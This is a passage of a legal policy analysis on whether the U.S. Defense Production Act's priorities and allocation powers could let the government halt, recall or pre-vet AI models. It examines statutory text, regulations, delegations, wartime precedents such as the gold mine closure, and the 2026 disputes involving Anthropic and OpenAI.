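# Whether the Defense Production Act can be used to halt or recall an AI model

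## The Act, and what it would mean to halt or recall an AI model

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* lets the U.S. president require private companies to fill defense orders first and, more broadly, allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for bombers, ventilators, hurricane repairs and infant formula, in each case to get more of something or get it sooner. A newer question is whether a president could instead use these powers to make a company stop offering an AI model, withdraw one already in use, or submit its models for approval before release.

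The question became practical gradually. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, and the companies were due to start early the next year (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unless it supplied its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Although Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply its technology rather than halt it, he was probably threatening to use the Act's core power of compulsion, which *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting rule.

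By the summer the government was influencing which models reached the public. On June 2, 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to submit certain advanced models for a voluntary federal review 30 days before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which require a license before certain technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models in response. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration. At the end of September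 six AI companies joined Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

None of the 2026 steps on releases publicly relied on the Act. But a government would need a statute to make such steps compulsory, as Just Security pointed out about the June 2 order, and the Act is repeatedly suggested as one. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) lists it among three laws that might support compulsory review of AI models.

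### What survives of the 1950 statute

Congress modeled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the executive broad control over industry in the Second World War. The first version had seven titles, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service history (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). They let the president give defense production priority, requisition materials and property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control credit. Congress let four titles lapse in 1953. The titles on wages and prices and on labor disputes ended on April 30, and those on requisitioning and credit ended on June 30. A 2009 law formally repealed all four.

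Of the powers the Act has lost, requisition matters most for AI. A government that requisitions a thing takes it over and can then use it, store it or leave it idle. If Title II were still in force, a president who wanted a model off the market might try to seize its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and keep them out of use. It is unclear whether courts would allow this. Any power to halt a model under the Act would now have to come from the remaining titles, I, III and VII.

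Title I contains two powers of compulsion, both in section 101(a). Under the priorities power, an agency issues a rated order by putting a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract, which the supplier must normally accept and perform before any unrated work. The government can extend the priority to the supplier's contracts with its subcontractors. Orders are rated either "DO" or "DX", and DX orders come ahead of DO orders.

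Many rated orders are routine. Neenan and Nicastro found that the Pentagon includes a rating in virtually every eligible contract. Civilian agencies use ratings too. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Levin (2025) counted 515 rated orders and contracts that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued in about three months during the 2017 hurricane season. He also cited a $489.4 million contract under Title I for 30,000 General Motors ventilators in April 2020. An ordinary rated order to an AI company would give the government priority for the same product other customers get.

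The allocation power is wider and much less familiar. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have hardly used it since.

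Section 101(b) limits both powers. The president may use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The priorities power does not cover employment contracts, and the Act bars wage or price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

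Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that can relieve a shortage of something national defense requires. The sums can be large (the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in its 2027 budget), but they are incentives to expand production.

Title VII contains the Act's remaining provisions, including its definitions. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he needs it to administer or enforce the Act, a power Biden used in 2023. It also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate on a defense problem with the president's approval and receive a defense against antitrust claims in return. In June 2026 Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said companies in such agreements could communicate,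 work together and "essentially collude", as Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. Title VII also contains an express blocking power, which covers foreign mergers with, and takeovers of, American companies.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave the expiry date as September 30, 2026. Whether the powers are in force is a separate question from how far they reach.

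### Who exercises the powers

Congress gave the powers to the president, and presidents delegate them. The White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), signed by President Obama, still governs that delegation. It divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Commerce has all other materials, services and facilities. An AI model belongs in none of the five specific categories, so an order concerning one would ordinarily come from Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the rating system, also administers the export controls on which the government most likely relied in June 2026.

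Under the 2012 order, a secretary may use Title I only to support a program that has been determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others, so Commerce cannot make it itself. If officials wanted to use Title I on a model because of its skill at breaking into hospital networks, Homeland Security would first have to approve a program, presumably one to protect those networks. Commerce could then use the priorities or allocation power to support that program, or authorize another agency to place rated orders.

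An order to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market follows a separate procedure. Commerce makes the findings that section 101(b) requires and sends them to the White House, and the president has to approve them before Commerce can act. The executive order applies this procedure to "any material (including applicable services)", which is broader than Congress's wording.

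A president can change these arrangements by executive order. A later White House order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, did so for one energy power, which the secretaries of Commerce and Energy may now each exercise independently. However, a president cannot use an executive order to waive the conditions that Congress wrote into the Act.

### What counts as national defense

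The Act's major powers must all serve the national defense, a term Congress has greatly broadened. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". Congress rewrote the definition in 1953 to mention construction, stockpiling and military assistance to foreign nations. It added space in 1970 and emergency preparedness in 1994. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

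The current text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness under the federal disaster-relief statute and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

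Two of the supporting definitions matter for AI. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their destruction or degradation would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes economic security and public health. Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and reduce the country's vulnerability to them. FEMA lists both counterterrorism and infrastructure protection among the programs eligible for support under the Act. A government worried that a model could help attackers break into banks or water systems could easily describe that worry in these terms, though it would have been harder to do so under the Act's 1950 wording.

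Critics think the definition of national defense has been stretched too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes a wartime statute that has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". His main concern is subsidies. The wide definition isn't enough on its own to authorize a halt order, because it determines which purposes the Act's powers may serve and doesn't add to the list of things a president may order. Protecting the banking system from hackers can qualify as national defense, but that doesn't mean the Act permits every measure that would protect it.

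### Four different demands

"Stopping" an AI model can refer to at least four government demands, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

The mildest demand is testing before release. The developer gives officials access to a finished or nearly finished model, they examine it, and the developer still decides whether to release it. Leading developers already do this voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Testing becomes mandatory vetting if the developer may not release the model until the government has tested or approved it. Mandatory vetting also includes a second demand, because officials who can withhold approval can block the release.

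That second demand is a block on release, which keeps a model from the public before anyone outside the company depends on it. A block can be partial, and the rollout of GPT-5.6 came close to that. OpenAI went along with the government's vetting of its first users but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". As far as OpenAI's account shows, no formal order compelled it to comply.

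A halt order targets a service that is already running. The company must stop offering the model, and customers lose any products or working routines they have built on it, possibly within the day. A narrower order had this effect in June 2026, when Commerce told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) called the practical result "a global kill switch".

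A market recall is an order to withdraw a model already released. The word comes from cars and food, where the maker has to get back goods that buyers have taken home, and people were quick to use it in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and a Just Security essay about the same events was titled *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In that case the recall and the halt were the same act. The two differ only when someone other than the developer holds a copy of the model.

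### Hosted models and published weights

Whether anyone else has a copy depends on how the developer released the model. Most people use a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, as a hosted service. The user types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and only the answer is sent back, so the weights stay on those computers. The developer can end access by no longer answering requests.

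This is why the June shutdown was so fast. The government needed only one company, Anthropic, to comply, and Anthropic was subject to American law. Commerce's letter reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and within hours nobody could use either model. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore the service as easily as it had ended it.

Other developers publish their weights for download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's knowledge or help, and the developer cannot shut it off. The developer can take down its own download page and stop hosting the model, and the government could press American websites and cloud companies to do the same. Those steps would make the model harder to find and, for people without their own hardware, harder to run. They would not affect the copies already on other people's machines, many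 of them perhaps abroad, where an American order has little force. A complete recall would require every holder to delete every copy, and no one would have a list of the holders.

If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the timing of an order matters far more than its wording. Before publication, the government can keep the weights private by giving one instruction to one company. Afterward, it can at most slow their spread. With a hosted model, officials can wait to see how people use it and still shut it down. This difference explains some of the interest in vetting models before release.

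### The views in dispute

Lawyers, officials and companies disagree about how much of this the Act authorizes. On the broadest reading, the allocation power extends to a halt because its language about manner and conditions is open-ended. A narrower reading treats the Act as a law about getting things made and delivered, under which the president can direct supply but cannot ban a product. Some accept that the Act supports reporting, and perhaps testing, but think it gives no power to approve or refuse a release. Others think the Act matters mainly as a threat that moves companies before any judge sees the case, so they care less about what a court would eventually hold. A last group holds that only a new statute can give the government a stable power to halt a model. Several of these views are compatible, and some of the Act's closest readers hold more than one.

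## The view that the allocation power can reach a halt

The broadest reading of the Act rests on a 28-word clause in section 101(a), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The clause, which follows the priorities power, authorizes the president to allocate materials, services and facilities. He may do this "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A lawyer defending a halt order would argue that every part of this clause gives the president discretion, and that nothing in it requires what is allocated to stay on sale to the public.

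### The words of the statute

The broad reading depends mostly on the verb "allocate," which ordinarily means to divide something up and assign the shares. On that reading, assigning a thing to one use necessarily takes it away from the others, so a president who allocates all of it to defense leaves none for anyone else. The words "to such extent" support this reading because they set no limit on the defense share.

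"Manner" covers the form of the order, which could be a letter to one company or a published rule for a whole industry. "Conditions" is probably the most useful word for a government that wants to restrict a model without taking it over. The president might let a service continue only if the company checks its customers' identities or switches off the model's ability to write certain kinds of code. If the company can't meet the condition, the effect is a halt. Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown under export controls came about in much this way.

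The sentence also lets the president decide what defense requires, which gives courts a reason to defer to him. He needs to meet only one of its two tests, "necessary" or "appropriate", and "appropriate" is easier to meet.

Congress had already used most of this language in the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which the court quoted in *Walter Brown & Sons, Inc. v. Bowles*. That law let the president allocate a material or facility "in such manner, upon such conditions", but only once he was satisfied that defense requirements would "result in a shortage". Congress kept the wording on manner and conditions in 1950, but section 101(a) has no shortage requirement. Someone who reads the power broadly would treat the omission as deliberate and conclude that the president may now allocate things that are not scarce.

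That inference is reasonable but not compelling. Congress later made scarcity a condition of controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. It also kept the verb "allocate", and it is hard to see why anyone would allocate something when there was enough for everyone.

Wartime court decisions give the broad reading better support. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1942 power to "allocate" materials included the power to issue suspension orders, which withheld rationed goods from retailers who had broken the rationing rules. The Fifth Circuit relied on that ruling in *Bowles v. Jacobson* to uphold a suspension order as "a valid and constitutional exercise of the allocation power". In *Walter Brown & Sons, Inc. v. Bowles*, a three-judge court rejected the plaintiff's argument that Congress could not let officials suspend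 a business by administrative order.

Lawyers often presume that when Congress reuses a phrase, it adopts the meaning courts have already given it. If that holds here, "allocate" already covered some orders telling a firm to stop dealing in something by 1950. The suspension cases are also the closest precedents for stopping a business because of the harm it was doing. But that harm was diverting rationed goods from the people entitled to them, and each suspension protected a system for sharing out a limited supply.

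### A model, a hosted service and a data center

Even on the broad reading, the president may allocate only materials, services and facilities. The definition of each term in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* begins with "includes", so the listed examples aren't exhaustive.

A data center is the easy case because "facilities" includes all types of buildings and structures, and services relating to their use, except for farms, places of worship and private houses. The building qualifies, and the computing that its owner rents out by the hour very likely does too.

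Applying the power to a hosted model takes a little more argument. The allocation power covered only materials and facilities until Congress added services in 1991. The definition of services includes any effort needed for, or incidental to, the delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". A critical technology includes any technology the president designates as essential to the national defense, so he could designate frontier AI models and then treat answering customers' requests as a service connected with them. This argument is partly circular, because a critical technology item must itself be a material. The government would first have to show that the model counts as one, or that the hardware running it does, as the chips plainly do.

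The weights are the least certain of the three to be covered. "Materials" includes "products" and "items of supply", and a company that licenses its weights to customers is arguably supplying a product. The definition also includes technical information ancillary to the use of a material, and the government could argue that weights are information for using chips. Neither description fits perfectly, but a court could accept one of them without stretching the definition very far. The government would have more difficulty persuading the court that shutting down a service allocates it.

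### What the allocation rules let Commerce order

The Commerce Department's regulations give considerable support to the broad reading of the allocation power. The allocation rules in 15 CFR Part 700, under *Allocation Actions*, create three types of order.

A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. An allotment caps how much of something may go to a specific use. A directive is much more general. It requires a person "to take or refrain from taking certain actions". The rule's examples are orders to "stop or reduce production of an item", to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", and to divert them from one purpose to another.

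A directive may therefore require a firm to stop an activity. Applied to AI, it could forbid a company to use its servers to run a named model for the public, which on its face would be a halt order. Commerce issued this rule in 2014 and amended it in 2024, so the wording isn't just a holdover from the 1940s. The Energy Department's version, reproduced by FindLaw, describes directives in the same terms. Under the Transportation Department's rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an allocations directive normally takes precedence over every rated and unrated order the company holds.

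A company that receives an allocation order from Commerce must accept it. It may not charge more or impose worse terms because of the order. If it cannot comply in full, it must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

Under the same rules, Commerce may use allocation only if rated orders can't secure enough supply for defense, or if relying on them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to supplies for the ordinary economy. Commerce may not use allocation to ration goods or services at the retail level, which would probably rule out a cap on how many questions each subscriber may ask a chatbot. It must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers, and may not make any of them give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market".

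Before acting, Commerce must also prepare a plan that includes the written finding that the program serves national defense, the percentage or quantity of capacity it will allocate, the likely effect on the civilian market and any steps to soften that effect. Each order must have a start date and an end date, so an open-ended halt would break the rules, although Commerce could presumably issue a new order when the old one expired.

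A defender of the broad reading would answer that these are mostly limits the department has placed on itself. Section 101(d) requires each agency with allocation powers to issue rules on how it will use them, but leaves most of their content to the agency. Commerce could rewrite its rules, perhaps quickly, because the Act lets an agency skip advance public comment on a temporary rule when circumstances are urgent. That is correct, but if Commerce deleted its supply conditions to halt one company's model, it would weaken the government's case by showing a court exactly where the order departed from the department's previous understanding of the power.

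### The closing of the gold mines

The government has used allocation language to shut down a lawful industry at least once, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). By early 1941 the country faced a critical shortage of copper and other nonferrous metals, and of the machinery needed to mine them. The War Production Board and its predecessor gave important mines a high priority for equipment and gold mines the lowest. By March 1942 the gold mines in the case were running only on the machinery and supplies they already had.

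Then skilled miners became scarce too, as some were drafted and others left for better wages elsewhere. The only large reserve of experienced men was in the gold mines. On October 8, 1942, the Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which directed operators of nonessential gold mines to begin closing at once. After seven days they could not break new ore or do development work, and after 60 days they could do only the minimum needed to keep the mines safe, accessible and in repair. The order exempted small mines, let any operator appeal on grounds of exceptional hardship, and carried criminal penalties.

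L-208 cited the same provision that the courts were interpreting in the suspension cases, section 2(a) of a 1940 defense statute as amended in 1942. The order's preamble gave the reason as a shortage of critical materials used in gold mining, but the Supreme Court later found that a dominating consideration had been the hope of moving gold miners into copper and other essential mines. The Board closed the gold mines and expected the miners to move without directly ordering them to. The Court called the number who did "disappointingly small", though some moved to other essential war work. The Board revoked the order on June 30, 1945, after almost 33 months.

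No mine owner sued over the order until 1950, when only money was still at issue. The owners claimed that the government had taken their right to mine gold and owed them compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Court of Claims agreed in the case of six companies, after finding the order arbitrary. The government put its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the government had not occupied or used the mines, that the restriction was temporary, and that the losses were incidental to "lawful regulation of matters reasonably deemed essential to the war effort".

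This is the best precedent for the broad reading. Language almost identical to section 101(a) supported an order that closed working businesses, the Supreme Court described the result as lawful regulation, and the owners received no compensation. The Court also did not object that the order pursued one of its aims indirectly. A president who closed an AI service to free its computers, or even its engineers, for other work would follow the same pattern.

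The case is limited as precedent, though, because the Court was deciding a question of compensation and did not need to define how far the word "allocate" reaches. The owners argued that the order was arbitrary, so the Court did consider whether its purposes were proper. But the two purposes it approved, conserving equipment and making miners available, both concerned things the war effort lacked. Justice Harlan, who dissented because he thought the owners deserved compensation, called the order, L-208, the only one of the Second World War that by its terms required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe economic cost. If he was right, the precedent for a complete shutdown is a single order issued during total mobilization.

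### Metals in the 1950s and masks in 2020

Practice under the Act itself has been milder. The Korean War rationing of aluminum and copper, which Rozenshtein recounts, was meant to leave enough metal for weapons. A manufacturer whose civilian products needed more copper than its ration allowed had to make fewer of them, redesign them or stop, but this lost production was a side effect of rationing the metal. Under today's regulations, the ration would be an allotment. The general system was also short-lived, as Congress ended most of the allocation authority over the civilian market in 1953, the year of the armistice.

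The most instructive recent case is FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), a pandemic allocation order under section 101 that took effect on April 7. It barred the export of N95 masks, other filtering respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves without FEMA's explicit approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to allow the export, return the goods for domestic use, or buy them through a rated order.

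FEMA said that domestic need exceeded supply. President Trump had already found that health resources of this kind were scarce, critical and essential. FEMA generally exempted American manufacturers with pre-2020 export agreements if at least 80 percent of their domestic production of the item had stayed in the United States over the previous 12 months. The agency extended the rule twice. It expired on June 30, 2021, leaving no restrictions on these items, according to FEMA's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021).

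Two features of the rule matter for AI. First, it was a prohibition. FEMA wrote in its analysis of compliance costs that the rule "only prohibits conduct, namely certain exports". Second, it required prior approval, so a company that wanted to ship masks abroad had to wait for an official to agree. A government that wanted to approve AI releases case by case could cite the rule as an example of the allocation power working through permissions. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter described the export restriction as "novel" in *For Domestic Use Only* (2020), and FEMA held the masks back so that American hospitals that were short of them could use them.

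### Reserving a company's computers

The allocation power fits AI most naturally where computing capacity is scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 AI chips. It uses 65,000 to run its model for the public and 35,000 to train and test new models, and it needs at least 15,000 to offer customers an acceptable service. The government is building a computing-intensive program to find and repair flaws in the software that runs power grids and banks. If the Commerce Department issues a set-aside for this program, the effect on the public service depends on how many chips the order reserves.

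| Chips reserved for defense | Chips left | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 70,000 | The company cuts training sharply and the public service continues |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | Training stops, and the public service runs at about 60 percent of its usual capacity |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | The public service closes, or survives only for a few large customers |

In the last row, the government ends a public AI service through an order that doesn't mention the service. The order would cover only chips, and its stated purpose would be to protect critical infrastructure. The broad reading is most convincing here if the program really needs 90,000 chips and can't get them through ordinary rated orders, because the order would then be a conventional use of the allocation power on a new kind of facility.

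A set-aside may not work if the government wants to halt a particular model more than it wants the chips, because a set-aside doesn't single out a model. The company decides how to use its remaining capacity, and it might drop harmless products to keep the one that worries officials. It might also rent chips from a cloud provider and carry on. To prevent this, Commerce would have to add a directive naming the model, and the order would then be hard to present as a matter of computing capacity.

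The rule that the burden be shared equitably is another obstacle. If five companies each had 100,000 chips, an equitable order for 90,000 would take 18,000 from each. Each company would keep 82,000, and because its public service needs only 65,000, no service would have to close. Taking all 90,000 from one company would put it out of the civilian market while its competitors lost nothing. Commerce might be able to justify this, but only with a reason such as no other company having a suitable model or suitable chips.

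Whether anyone uses the reserved chips is also evidence of the order's purpose. At $2 per chip per hour, 90,000 chips cost about $130 million a month. A government that places rated orders for all of them has to pay that amount, which is some evidence that it needs the capacity. But Commerce's allocation rules don't provide for paying a company whose reserved capacity sits idle. If the chips sat idle for months, the company would have good evidence that the order was meant to close its service.

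### From scarcity to danger

In all of these precedents the government stopped an activity to free something scarce, not to protect the public from a dangerous product. It closed gold mines to release miners and machinery, limited civilian use of metals such as copper to leave more for weapons, and kept masks in the country for American hospitals. It cut off supplies to the suspended retailers so that rationed goods would reach the right people.

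A halt order against a dangerous model would have a different purpose. If officials believed a model could help criminals shut down hospitals, they would want nobody to have it, and they might have no use for the computers they had idled. The precedents show only that an allocation order can stop a business when the government wants something the business was using.

The case for going further would have to rest on the Act's text. Section 101(a) requires a national defense purpose and does not mention scarcity. National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. Congress also declared in section 4502 of the U.S. Code (2023) that the Act's authorities should be used "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". A lawyer could argue from these provisions that the president may allocate a hosted service away from the general public because some of its users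 are planning attacks.

The argument relies heavily on a declaration of policy, which guides how officials use their powers but does not create new ones. The same declaration describes the government's action as the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Switching off a model purely because it is dangerous would take it out of ordinary use without diverting anything to defense.

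One version of the order avoids this problem. Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. For 90 days, Commerce allocates it exclusively to hospitals, banks, power companies and the firms that write their software, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The public can't use it during that time. This order has a defense purpose, a group of users who benefit and an end date, and it resembles the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. It is probably the most defensible halt under the allocation power.

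An AI model differs somewhat from masks or copper. A mask sent to Canada is not available in Ohio, but a member of the public can use a model without taking it away from a hospital. The two compete only for computing time, and if that ran short, rated orders could put the hospital first. The real reason for excluding the public would be that some of them are attackers. Whether the Act permits a halt on grounds of danger depends largely on whether a court would accept that reason as part of allocating a service.

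### Who holds the broad reading

Several lawyers read the allocation language broadly, but for purposes other than halting a model. Rozenshtein thinks its "sheer breadth" arguably favors the government in the dispute over the Pentagon's February 2026 demand for Claude without Anthropic's contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could say that it wanted the same model on different conditions, and the statute lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein's conclusion doesn't transfer easily to an order that nobody use a model, because the government in that dispute wanted more use of one.

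James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, is warier. He thinks the allocation clause reads like something that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He also notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken a broad view of the Act's compulsory powers. But they hold that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make, which again is about supply.

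In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) writes more generally that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government", and suggests that a socialist president would do well to read it carefully. He is writing about renewable energy and makes no claim about banning a product.

None of these writers defends a halt order aimed purely at safety. Ball and Frazier have compulsory review in mind, which is less demanding than a halt.

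## The view that the Act can direct supply but cannot ban a product

On the narrow reading, the compulsory powers in Title I exist to get things to whoever needs them for national defense. The president can decide who receives a product and who receives it first, even if some customers end up with less of it or none. But on this reading the Act doesn't authorize a ban on a product, however dangerous, because a ban doesn't supply anyone.

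The argument is strongest for the priorities power, because that power works entirely through purchases.

### How a rated order works

The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a rated order as a purchase order or contract, at any level of the supply chain, that supports a program the government has approved for priority treatment. Normally, only an agency with authority from Commerce or a company that is itself filling a rated order can place one. The buyer names an item, which can be a physical product, a service, a process or technical information.

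The order must carry a rating that combines the priority level with a program code, such as DO-A1 or DX-A1 for a military aircraft contract. It also needs an authorized signature, a standard statement that the rules apply, and a delivery date. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count as dates.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In emergencies, the buyer can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It can't reject the order because unrated customers ordered first.

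Once the supplier accepts a rated order, it rearranges its other work only as far as the delivery date requires. It places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs. The buyer may not use a rating to get more supplies than it needs or to get them earlier than necessary.

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security orders 5,000 hours of an AI model's time, to be delivered by March 1, to check power companies' software for flaws. If the developer is short of computing capacity, its other customers wait. Once it has delivered the 5,000 hours, the order is complete and the other customers get their capacity back.

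A halt order doesn't fit this procedure, because no agency is buying anything and the company has nothing to deliver on the due date. Section 101(a) covers "contracts or orders", and the orders it means are commercial ones, though a government lawyer might point out that a halt is also an order in the everyday sense. The section gives performance under a defense order priority over performance under "any other contract or order", which makes sense only if the orders are commercial ones competing for a supplier's time. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* defines a rated order in the same commercial terms as Commerce does.

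An agency could instead try to buy all of the company's capacity so that none remained for the public. The rule against ordering more than the buyer needs would prevent this unless the agency needed all of it. Even then, the company would have to keep the model running to fill the order, so the priorities power couldn't make it turn off a dangerous model.

### When a company may refuse a rated order

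Under 15 CFR 700.13(c), a supplier may refuse a rated order on any of five grounds, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Ground for refusal | How it could arise for an AI company |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't or can't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | An agency rejects the usage policy that all other customers accept |
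| The supplier doesn't supply the item or perform the service | An agency orders a version of the model that the company has never offered |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | An agency orders an unreleased model that only the company's researchers use |
| The buyer, if it isn't the U.S. government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A rival developer with a defense contract orders the model |
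| Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related statutes | Commerce has already reserved the necessary computers for another program |

These grounds appear in the 2019 Code of Federal Regulations. In February 2026, Rozenshtein quoted identical wording for the ground about items not supplied. Commerce has changed Part 700 since 2019, including in July and August 2026, so a company facing an order would need to check the current text.

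If an agency tried to write a halt as a rated order, the company could refuse it as a service it doesn't perform, since AI companies sell access to their models, not the withdrawal of a model. However, all five grounds for refusal apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could remove this defense in a particular case. The company could still object under the statute that there is no contract to perform.

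### The limit on controlling the civilian market

The allocation power doesn't need a buyer in the same way, so the narrow reading must rely on other limits. The most specific is 50 U.S.C. 4511(b) (section 101(b) of the Act), which bars the president from using either Title I power to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings, one about scarcity and one about hardship.

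The Act requires the two findings only when the government sets out to control the general distribution of a material among civilians. Summaries sometimes state this limit too broadly. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August 2026 that the president may not use Title I authorities at all without the findings. If that were right, the Pentagon would need a scarcity finding for each of the routine contracts it rates.

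The energy provision next to it, section 4511(c), applies only to the separate power to maximize domestic energy supplies. It restricts control of "materials, services, and facilities in the marketplace", which is plainly wider than "any material in the civilian market", but that wording can't be used to support the narrow reading for an order about AI.

Congress added subsection (b) in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953, when it ended most allocation in the civilian market. It kept an exception for shortages in which defense demand would otherwise disrupt civilian supply badly enough to cause hardship.

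Both findings assume that national defense needs the material and that there isn't enough for everyone. An invented example shows the problem Congress had in mind. Mills produce 100 tons of a metal each month, civilian factories normally buy 90, and defense suddenly needs 60. If agencies take all 60 tons from the nearest mills, those mills' customers may close while factories elsewhere operate normally. The government can reduce the damage by controlling distribution and dividing the remaining 40 tons among civilian factories.

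A halt order doesn't have this structure, because the government has no defense requirement for the model it wants to remove, and the order itself causes the dislocation.

In practice, a president can make the findings in a few lines. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on July 30, made both findings for critical minerals recoverable from scrap. It repeats the statute's wording almost exactly and gives no figures. A year earlier, a proclamation found that copper input materials and high-quality copper scrap met the same criteria, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

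A president could use the same form for an AI model, but would have to certify that national defense needs a scarce product while ordering its only supplier to stop providing it. With scrap minerals, the government was actually concerned about inadequate supply.

### Whether a hosted model is a material or a service

The government's best reply is that subsection (b) doesn't apply, because the limit covers "any material" and people who use a hosted model are buying a service. On that view, the president could allocate the service without finding that it was scarce.

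The section's history supports this reply. When Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, it also added them to the energy power and rewrote the limit on that power to cover them, but it left "any material" in subsection (b) unchanged. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, and it is hard to explain why Congress would update one limit and overlook the other a few lines away.

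A company would respond by citing the Act's definitions, which Congress rewrote in 1992. In the U.S. Code, "materials" includes products and "services ancillary to the use of" products. The company could argue that the model is a product and that customers use it by having it answer their requests. But "ancillary" suggests a supporting service such as installation or maintenance, and the answers are all that most subscribers pay for.

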